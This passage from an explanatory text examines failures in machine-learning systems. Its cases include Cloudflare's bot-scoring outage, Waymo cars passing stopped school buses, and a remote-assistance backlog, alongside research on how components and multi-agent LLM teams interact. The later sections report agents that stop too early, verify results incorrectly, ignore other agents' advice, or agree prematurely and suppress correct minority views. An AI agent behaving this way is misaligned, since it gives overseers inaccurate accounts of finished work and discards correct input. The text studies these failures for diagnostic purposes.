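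An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. The engineers first tried to repair a storage service that depended on the proxy. They were not confident of the real cause until 13:37, and they stopped the bad files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had put a correct file in place and most traffic was flowing again, though some services took until 17:06 to recover.

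Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older version of the proxy to the new one. The older version didn't crash, but it failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero. Cloudflare doesn't describe the code responsible, but most likely zero was a default value that stayed in place when the module failed. Because a score of zero marks a request as a bot, customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing. A default score typical of humans would have let in both real visitors and bots.

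During the outage, Cloudflare's email security service also lost access to data on the reputation of internet addresses and became less accurate at detecting spam. No emails were delayed, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

The five-minute refresh protects the model against adversarial drift but leaves little time to notice a bad file. Cloudflare could send each new file to a few machines first, but the other machines would then use a slightly older file. Checking each file for duplicate names or an unexpected number of model features would add almost no delay. Cloudflare said it would treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users, and add more switches for turning off a product feature across the whole network. Such a switch would have shortened the outage only once the engineers knew which product feature to turn off.

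### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week, and it considered it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

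The school district in Austin, Texas, checked footage from its bus cameras only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. By 20 November, the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a conflict between two behaviours. A Waymo car should stay stopped while a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, but it should also avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

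The feature for priority vehicles existed before the software release of 20 August 2025, but the behaviour appeared only with that release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The filing gives no example, but suppose the new method predicted that a stopped bus was about to turn across the car's path. Getting out of the way would be right if the bus were moving off, but not while children were still boarding.

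This resembles the bank whose decision thresholds became outdated when a model improved. The new predictions may well have been more accurate on average, but testing only their accuracy would not have shown how the priority-vehicle feature would use them. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles and every driverless release from 20 August up to, but not including, the 5 November release.

### The fix of November 2025

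In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, clearing the way for another vehicle no longer outweighs staying stopped for a school bus. This is a better remedy than restoring the old predictions, which would have left the conflict between the two behaviours in place for a later update to expose.

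Because of the staged rollout, some cars kept the faulty software for almost two weeks while schools were open. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 cases had occurred after Waymo gave assurances about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working as intended and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. The timing doesn't prove that the updates had failed, because some of the cars involved may not have received the correction yet.

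On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, when every affected car already had the new software. As with many medical device recalls, no equipment had to go back to the manufacturer.

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that figure is right, it couldn't have revealed the fault, because Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. Averages over all driving are also a poor measure of safety in rare situations, such as encountering a stopped school bus.

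Early signs suggested that the conflict over priority vehicles was not the only problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, Austin had counted 20 cases and Atlanta six by 5 December, and Austin said the latest came after Waymo announced its fix. Some cases may not have led to a citation, or Waymo may not have known of them. But if some had other causes, the fix could not be expected to prevent them.

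### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, described a different failure in March 2026. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

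Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but there was no crash.

Waymo's software acted correctly until a human assistant's answer overrode it. The November fix concerned priority vehicles and would not have prevented the incident. Testing the driving software would not have prevented it either, unless the tests included assistants who make mistakes.

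A human check is useful if people are more accurate than the software on the cases it sends them, but it also matters how much harm each kind of mistake can do. A wrong "Yes" from the assistant makes the car wait a little longer, while a wrong "No" can send it towards children in the road. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 such questions, half of them about buses with active signals, and are right 98% of the time in both cases. They would cause ten needless waits and ten illegal passings. If the car needed a "No" from two people before passing, and they made mistakes independently, the expected number of illegal passings would fall to 0.2. But two people who look at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. A second check also takes time and doubles the work for some questions.

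Before the January incident, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 3 December 2025). A company that fails to answer such questions can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Users who suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power had no comparable way to get an answer.

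### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB also listed a case from 14 January 2026 involving a bus on a special-needs route, and later began investigating another from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

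Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. The period after the fix is also much longer than the one before. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and 25 in the 17 weeks after that, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 1.5. That would still be a disappointing result, but the correction could have removed one cause and left others.

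Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because citations depend on someone reviewing bus footage and reporting violations, as the late discovery in Austin shows, and schools are closed for much of the summer. To judge the trend, NHTSA needs the number of illegal passings per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, it asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one.

### The San Francisco blackout

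Waymo's cars also relied on answers from people on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and sometimes also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, had cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

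A simple queue shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in about one minute out of 600, and the assistants catch up soon afterwards. Now a blackout raises the number to 30 a minute for an hour:

| Minutes since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
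| 15 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 (power returns) | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 90 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 120 | 0 | None |

The backlog takes another hour to clear after the power returns, because the assistants have spare capacity for only 10 answers a minute. Real traffic could make this worse, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the cars behind it, and those may then need help too.

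A larger fleet can be more vulnerable to an event that makes many cars request help at once. When requests are independent, their random variation grows only with the square root of their average number. A fleet that averages 1,000 requests a minute instead of 10 has a standard deviation of about 32, so capacity for 1,100 is enough for almost every ordinary minute. That is only 10% above its average demand, whereas the small fleet needed capacity for twice its average. If a blackout triples demand in both fleets, the small fleet's assistants can still answer two thirds of the requests, but the large fleet's can answer only 37%. An operator who plans for independent requests will therefore tend to remove the spare capacity needed in a blackout.

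Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked during smaller outages. Afterwards, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively. Because the requests have a common cause, the cars can use one piece of information about the whole area instead of asking separately about hundreds of dark lights. In the example, halving the 20 extra requests a minute would reduce the total to 20, which the assistants could just handle. However, fewer checks also give people fewer chances to notice that a particular junction is unsafe.

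Many simultaneous requests can also overload a system that is recovering. When Cloudflare restored its feature file, so many customers tried to log in to its control panel that the panel became slow or unavailable for nearly an hour. As in the Gmail incident, automatic retries added to the load.

### Which faults a drift detector could have caught

At Cloudflare, a detector on incoming web requests would have had nothing to detect, since the fault was in the feature file. A detector on the bot scores would have reacted almost immediately on the older proxy, where every score became zero. It could hardly have been much faster than the automated test that detected the outage after three minutes, but it would have pointed engineers to Bot Management, which might have saved them much of the two hours they spent looking elsewhere. To prevent the outage, Cloudflare needed to check the file before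 sending it out.

Monitoring how often the cars passed stopped school buses would have helped, and this is essentially how Waymo's engineers found the fault. Monitoring the camera images would not have, because the buses looked the same as before. The 12 citations over about seven weeks come to 1.7 a week. If the earlier rate was one every ten weeks, a CUSUM on weekly counts would detect the increase in two or three weeks, with an average of at least 100 weeks between false alarms. The counts would need to come promptly from the cars themselves, since Austin's footage was not examined until after the Atlanta incident. They should also be relative to the number of stopped buses, or the start of the school year alone could set off an alarm. Earlier detection would have had limited benefit, because Waymo took more than two weeks to finish rolling out the correction after deciding to release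 it.

A drift detector is poorly suited to catching the remote assistant's mistake. If assistants have always been wrong about 2% of buses, there is no drift to detect. Waymo could estimate the error rate by having other people review a random sample of answers, or by asking assistants about buses whose status it already knows.

During the blackout, a detector tracking the number of requests could have raised an alarm within a minute. In the example, the chance of 30 or more requests in a normal minute is less than one in a million. But the alarm alone would not have reduced the assistants' workload. To prevent a long backlog, Waymo would have needed a response that took effect within minutes, such as sending outage information to every car or stopping new trips in the area.

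## Studies of whole systems

Cloudflare's database query and memory limit had both worked until a change elsewhere made them fail together, and each of the two behaviours behind Waymo's recall was sensible on its own. Incident reports describe such failures one at a time. To learn more generally how components affect one another, researchers change or correct one part of a complete system and measure the final output. They also read the code and tests of open-source systems and examine records of failed runs.

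### Why component scores don't add up

Suppose a system has five components in a row, each right on 98% of inputs, and its output is correct only if all five are right. If their errors are independent, the system is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). But errors are rarely independent. For example, if all five components rely on the same camera, fog may cause them to fail on the same images. If they always fail together, the system is right 98% of the time.

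The calculation also assumes that each component does as well in the system as in its own test. Engineers might test a licence-plate reader on neatly cropped plates, but in the system it receives images from a detector that cuts off the plates' edges. If this lowers the reader's accuracy to 90%, the system's accuracy falls to about 83%, even though every component scores 98% in its own test. A later component can also repair earlier mistakes, for example by rejecting plate numbers that don't exist, which makes the system more accurate than the calculation predicts.

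Improving a component can even make the system worse. Suppose an object detector gives real objects a score of about 0.9, and a filter discards anything below 0.8. The detector is overconfident, because only 70% of the things it scores at 0.9 are real objects. Engineers recalibrate it to score them at 0.7. The scores are now accurate and their order is unchanged, so the detector's own tests show an improvement or no change. But the filter now discards nearly every real object. Lowering the filter's threshold fixes this, but only if someone knows the filter exists. This is the undeclared-consumer problem from the work on technical debt.

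### Correcting one component at a time

When several imperfect components contribute to a bad output, it's hard to tell which one to improve. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found out by having people do a component's job. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three steps:

1. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
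2. A language model writes the 500 most likely captions from those words, without seeing the photograph.
3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and chooses one.

Online workers corrected the output of one component, for example by removing objects that weren't in the picture. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining steps, and asked workers to rate the new caption. They did this for 1,000 photographs:

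| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. The experiment showed otherwise and cost $1,850, probably much less than building a better detector to find out. However, the corrections simulate nearly perfect components, and real engineering might achieve only part of the gain. The reranker also has an advantage because it comes last, so no later component can spoil its corrected output. It still can't choose a good caption if there isn't one. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's top ten.

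Correcting some of the detector's errors hardly improved the captions. When workers removed false words from the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions rose to 66.8%. When they only added words that the detector had missed, it rose to 58.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. An engineer who looked at the detector alone would have counted both false and missing words as errors, and might have put a lot of work into the missing ones.

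Other corrections made the captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption said that the bear was sitting on top of a computer. With a corrected list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model apparently gave a low probability to a bear with glasses and added a person to wear them. Correcting the detector's verbs slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, partly because the language model couldn't make sensible sentences from the right verbs.

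On average, though, the corrections worked well together, and the harmful cases were too few to outweigh the rest. Together, the three raised the share of satisfactory captions by 29.1 percentage points, compared with 27.5 for the sum of their separate gains.

### Improvements that survive retraining and still do harm

In the recalibrated detector example, engineers could repair the damage by adjusting the filter. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a problem that is harder to repair, which they call a self-defeating improvement. One model improves by its own measure, but a model that uses its output gets worse, even after engineers retrain the second model on the new output.

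They split the second model's error, beyond the lowest error that any system could achieve, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that remains even if the second model makes the best possible use of the first model's output. It can rise if the first model discards information that its own task doesn't need. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs the same way, which would make its output useless to a model that identifies dog breeds.

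Approximation error arises when the second model is too simple to use the first model's output well. If the first model becomes more accurate but its new output separates two classes along a curve, a second model that can only draw straight lines may do worse than it did with the old output. Estimation error arises when the second model could use the output but has too few training examples to learn how.

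A fourth problem can arise when the errors of two upstream models cancel out, because improving one model can then make the combined result less accurate. Suppose two models estimate a distance and are typically wrong by 2 metres, but always in opposite directions, so their average is exact. Engineers then replace the first with a model that is typically wrong by only 1 metre, but whose errors are unrelated to the second's. Even the best weighted average is now typically wrong by about 0.9 metres.

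Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that finds cars and pedestrians with two cameras. A first model estimates disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. The system converts this to distance with the formula

distance = C / disparity

where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means 10 metres and one of 8 pixels means 50 metres. An estimate that is one pixel too low adds about 0.3 metres to the first distance and 7 metres to the second. The original model had learned to minimise errors in distance, so it concentrated on faraway points. The researchers trained a new version to minimise errors in disparity, and its average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two kinds of detector on each version's output. The scores are average precision, where higher is better:

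| Task and detector | Original disparity model | New disparity model | True distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The new model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, where most of the cars are, so Wu and colleagues attribute the loss on cars to upstream error. The model improved only by a measure its makers had chosen, and not in the sense that mattered. But teams usually judge a model by a measure of their own and can't check that measure against every system that uses the model.

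The loss on pedestrians is more surprising, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. The researchers attributed it to the detectors' training data, which also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes the new model blurred. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new model than with the original, scoring 34.2 against 30.5 and 46.1 against 44.1. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because removing the suspected cause eliminated the loss.

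The small losses on cars are weaker evidence, since the published scores have no margins of error and retraining alone can change a model's answers, as Yan and colleagues' negative flips show. Every detector did far better with true distances (last column), so a large enough improvement in the first model would help them all.

Changes that are harmless individually can also do damage together, as in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself while in use. In one configuration, the system accepted seven individually safe changes at once. The detector had been better at recognising fakes than real images, but afterwards it recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not fix this. Accepting the changes one at a time would at least have shown which one caused the reversal.

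### Models without specifications

Ordinary software also consists of parts that depend on one another, but fixing one part usually helps. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) attributes this difference from machine learning to specifications, which define the correct output for each input. In a program that calculates taxes, one component adds up income and another works out deductions. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the bug is in the first component. Once engineers fix it, the result can't get worse unless another component already had a bug.

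Nobody can write such a specification for a caption. Engineers use machine learning because they can't state the rule, so they judge a model by how often its answers are good enough. This average doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong, and the next component's performance may depend on which inputs those are.

Kästner and colleagues agree that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either, and they conclude that the problem is old and that engineers have tools for it. Telephone companies met it when they added call forwarding and call waiting, which each worked alone but conflicted when a call reached a busy line. Software engineers call this a feature interaction.

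Specifying each part may not prevent an unwanted interaction. Suppose one blog plug-in replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. Each works as intended. But if the smiley plug-in runs first, it changes the last two characters of the weather tag, and the weather plug-in no longer recognises the tag. Nobody could have foreseen this from either plug-in alone, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of plug-ins.

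Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, writing down at least each model's goals and assumptions, and limiting how components can affect one another. They also suggest deciding in advance how to resolve unforeseen conflicts. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map give different speeds, a car can always use the lowest. This rule doesn't require a list of possible conflicts, but it works only where one option is clearly safer. Using the lowest speed could be dangerous on a motorway if one component wrongly gives a speed of zero.

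Their essay argues from examples and doesn't measure how often models interact badly. It does explain why the caption reranker was so valuable. The reranker learned from complete captions, so it could learn to give lower ranks to the kinds of sentence that the other two components tend to get wrong.

### Interactions that Rasa's tests missed

In *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted the interactions in Rasa, open-source software that companies such as Adobe and Airbus use to build customer-service chatbots. Rasa splits a message into words, turns the words into numbers, classifies what the user wants, extracts details such as a price range, and decides what to do next. Developers choose from 29 components for these steps, 15 of which contain a total of 23 machine-learning models.

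The researchers found 43 patterns of interaction that involve at least one learned component. By filling in the specific components that can take part in each pattern, they arrived at 230 instances. They then ran Rasa's 461 test cases and recorded which components ran together. The table covers the 199 instances that they could check this way:

| Type of interaction | Example | Instances tested |
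|---|---|---|
| Data dependency | A classifier uses features that another component computed | 17 of 95 |
| Confidence checking | A component rejects a classification whose score is too low | 0 of 50 |
| Output selection | A component chooses between actions that several others propose | 0 of 18 |
| Output refinement | A rule replaces "moderate" with the standard value "mid" | 1 of 4 |
| Functional equivalence | Two components do the same job side by side | 3 of 18 |
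| Priority order | One component's answer takes precedence over another's | 4 of 7 |
| Usage constraints | One component works only together with another | 5 of 7 |

The tests covered 93.2% of the program's statements but only 15.1% of these interactions, because 86% of the test cases checked a single function or component. A developer who looked only at statement coverage would think the tests were thorough.

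A recalibrated model can do the most damage in confidence checking, because a fixed threshold determines what happens to its scores. Rasa's tests included no interactions of this kind. This doesn't show that Rasa had bugs there, and many of the combinations may be rare in practice. But the 15.1% figure overstates how thorough the tests were, because it counts every interaction whose components ran in the same test, even if the test didn't check the result.

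A team needs test cases as well as measurements of its models' accuracy. About 57% of the code that Cao and colleagues classified prepares data for a model or processes its output. When they planted artificial bugs in Rasa, they found that many bugs in data-processing code might be detectable only by test cases, not by a drop in the models' scores.

### Apollo, and tests with a running car

Apollo, the self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, combines models in longer chains. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes how version 9.0 reads a traffic light in three steps. The first proposes a region of the image where the light should be, the second finds its exact position, and the third uses a model to recognise its colour. If the first step proposes the wrong region, even an accurate colour model will fail because it never receives the part of the image that shows the light.

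Peng and colleagues studied the code of an earlier version in 2020. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that they found 28 neural networks, some of which use the output of one or more of the others. Kästner and colleagues give 18 for the same study, perhaps because they counted differently. Ordinary code filters out invalid outputs and compensates for some of the networks' weaknesses. Testing a network alone therefore counts mistakes that this code would keep from reaching the car's controls, and misses mistakes in the code itself.

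According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Peng and colleagues concluded that Baidu's Apollo lacked adequate tests of the whole system. Apollo's tests ran 21.5% of the code's statements, compared with 93.2% for Rasa. Baidu may have had other tests that it didn't publish with the code.

Even a perfect test of the image models would leave out the car's own movement. In an offline test, engineers run a driving model on recorded images and compare its steering with the human driver's. In a simulator, the model's steering determines the next image. Suppose two models each make errors that would move the car 5 centimetres sideways every second. The first model's errors alternate between left and right, while the second's are always to the left. Offline, their errors have the same average size. In a simulator, the first model keeps the car near the middle of the lane. The second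 model's car crosses the line after 15 seconds if it starts with 75 centimetres to spare and the model never corrects its course.

A good model would steer back to the middle of the lane when the car was off-centre. Careful human drivers seldom leave the middle, so the recordings contain few images that can test this. An offline test can also make a model look worse than it is. A large steering error on a single image counts heavily in the average, even though a car that corrects it a tenth of a second later has hardly moved off course.

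Offline tests are still useful because they need few resources, are repeatable and use real images. A simulator shows the consequences of each decision, but its images and its other drivers' behaviour are approximations. A model that fails only in heavy rain could pass in a simulator that renders rain poorly.

### Teams of language-model agents

The components of newer systems are often language models that send one another messages. In such a multi-agent system, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Because the messages are ordinary text, the interfaces between agents are even less fixed than those between Apollo's models.

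Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of such systems at work, called traces. Their collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps, losing earlier parts of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification |
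| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result incorrectly |

Only some of these are interaction failures, such as one agent ignoring another's input. Others, such as repeating steps or stopping too early, can happen with a single agent.

To check that the categories were clear, the researchers measured how well human raters agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

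The raters reached a kappa of 0.88, which means they agreed 94% of the time if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. A language model that labelled the traces reached a kappa of 0.77 when compared with the experts.

Other raters have found the task harder. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three software engineers independently labelled traces with four categories derived from Cemri and colleagues' list. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62, which would mean 81% agreement under the same assumption about chance. All three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases. Choosing one main cause is probably harder than listing every failure present, for the same reason that Nushi and colleagues couldn't attribute a bad caption to a single component. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that judged the same runs also disagreed about why the runs had failed. Because raters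 disagree this much, small differences between the percentages in such studies mean little.

A list of the mistakes in failed runs also can't show which ones matter, because the same mistakes may be common in runs that succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The agents answered questions in rounds and saw one another's answers after the first round. The researchers built their error categories from 3,211 failed runs, then had a language model label errors in 500 successful runs without access to the outcome. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful runs.

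| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so most must have been harmless or corrected by other agents. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams differ from the others in that they recover from mistakes. This is partly true by definition, since a team that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. The figures for early agreement are more informative, because a team can agree early and still be right.

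### How errors spread between agents

Controlled experiments can test whether a different arrangement of agents would have prevented a failure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with the same amount of computing. When agents worked independently, with no check on their results, errors in the traces grew by a factor of 17.2. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* notes that the factor was 4.4 with a central coordinator. The effect on performance depended on the task. Central coordination greatly improved structured financial reasoning, while independent agents did 70% worse at planning a sequence of steps.

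*Biological Motifs* also offers a simple model of the difference. Suppose five agents each do part of a task with a 2% chance of error, and any uncaught error ruins the result. Without a coordinator, the team fails 9.6% of the time, or 4.8 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the team fails about 2.5% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as one agent. The first factor is 3.9 times the second, the same ratio as 17.2 to 4.4.

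But the model doesn't explain the measured factors. If errors are independent, as it assumes, a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. In smaller teams, one error must have caused others, or the two factors measure different things. The 17.2 is based on errors counted in the traces, so it doesn't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed.

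An error can spread just because the next agent trusts it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast events one after another. In one case, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents criticised one another's forecasts instead, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. These are individual cases, but Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger sample. After agents agreed too early, they ignored a tool's result 2.8 times as often as in comparable runs.

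Adding agents helps only if they don't copy one another. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. Pitre and colleagues found no significant drop in failures when they increased teams from three agents to seven. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy made agents switch answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. On questions that combine several facts, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. For tasks like these, a designer would do better to improve the agents' evidence than to reorganize the team.

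### Whether stronger models remove these failures

Many of the failures Cemri and colleagues listed, such as forgetting the conversation or stopping too early, look like weaknesses of the language models of the time. If so, stronger models should remove them without any change to the system. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models would not be enough, because a team also needs clear roles and proper checks. This was a conjecture, though improving the organisation did raise success rates in their tests.

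Later results give each side some support. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three newer models that investigated faults. The table shows how often each model checked its result incorrectly:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The rate varies a lot between models, which suggests that using a better model lowers it. But even the best of the three made this mistake in two thirds of its failed runs. None of the three was among the strongest models by autumn 2026, so the current rate could be lower.

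Reporting a mistake as a percentage of failed runs can also hide progress. Suppose an older model fails on 50 of 100 tasks and checks its result incorrectly in 94% of those failures, while a newer one fails on 20 and does so in 66%. The mistake still occurs in most of the newer model's failures, but the number of tasks it affects has fallen from 47 to about 13. To show whether the mistake has become less common, researchers would have to report the failures that involve it as a share of all tasks attempted.

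Adding a stronger model to a system can cause new failures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents could consult a stronger model while repairing software. Mistakes in verification remained common among the failed runs, and agents that didn't choose when to consult the stronger model often ignored its advice. Ignored advice was much less common on another benchmark. Some increase in this failure was inevitable, because an agent without an adviser has no advice to ignore, but ignoring advice still limits how much the stronger model can help.

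Stronger models might also remove failures between agents by making teams unnecessary. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that coordination does more harm than good when a single agent already performs well. A company could then replace its planner, programmer and tester agents with one model. But two companies whose agents negotiate a contract can't merge them, because each agent has information that the other must not see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with such private information and describes failures missing from Cemri and colleagues' list, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability a task requires.
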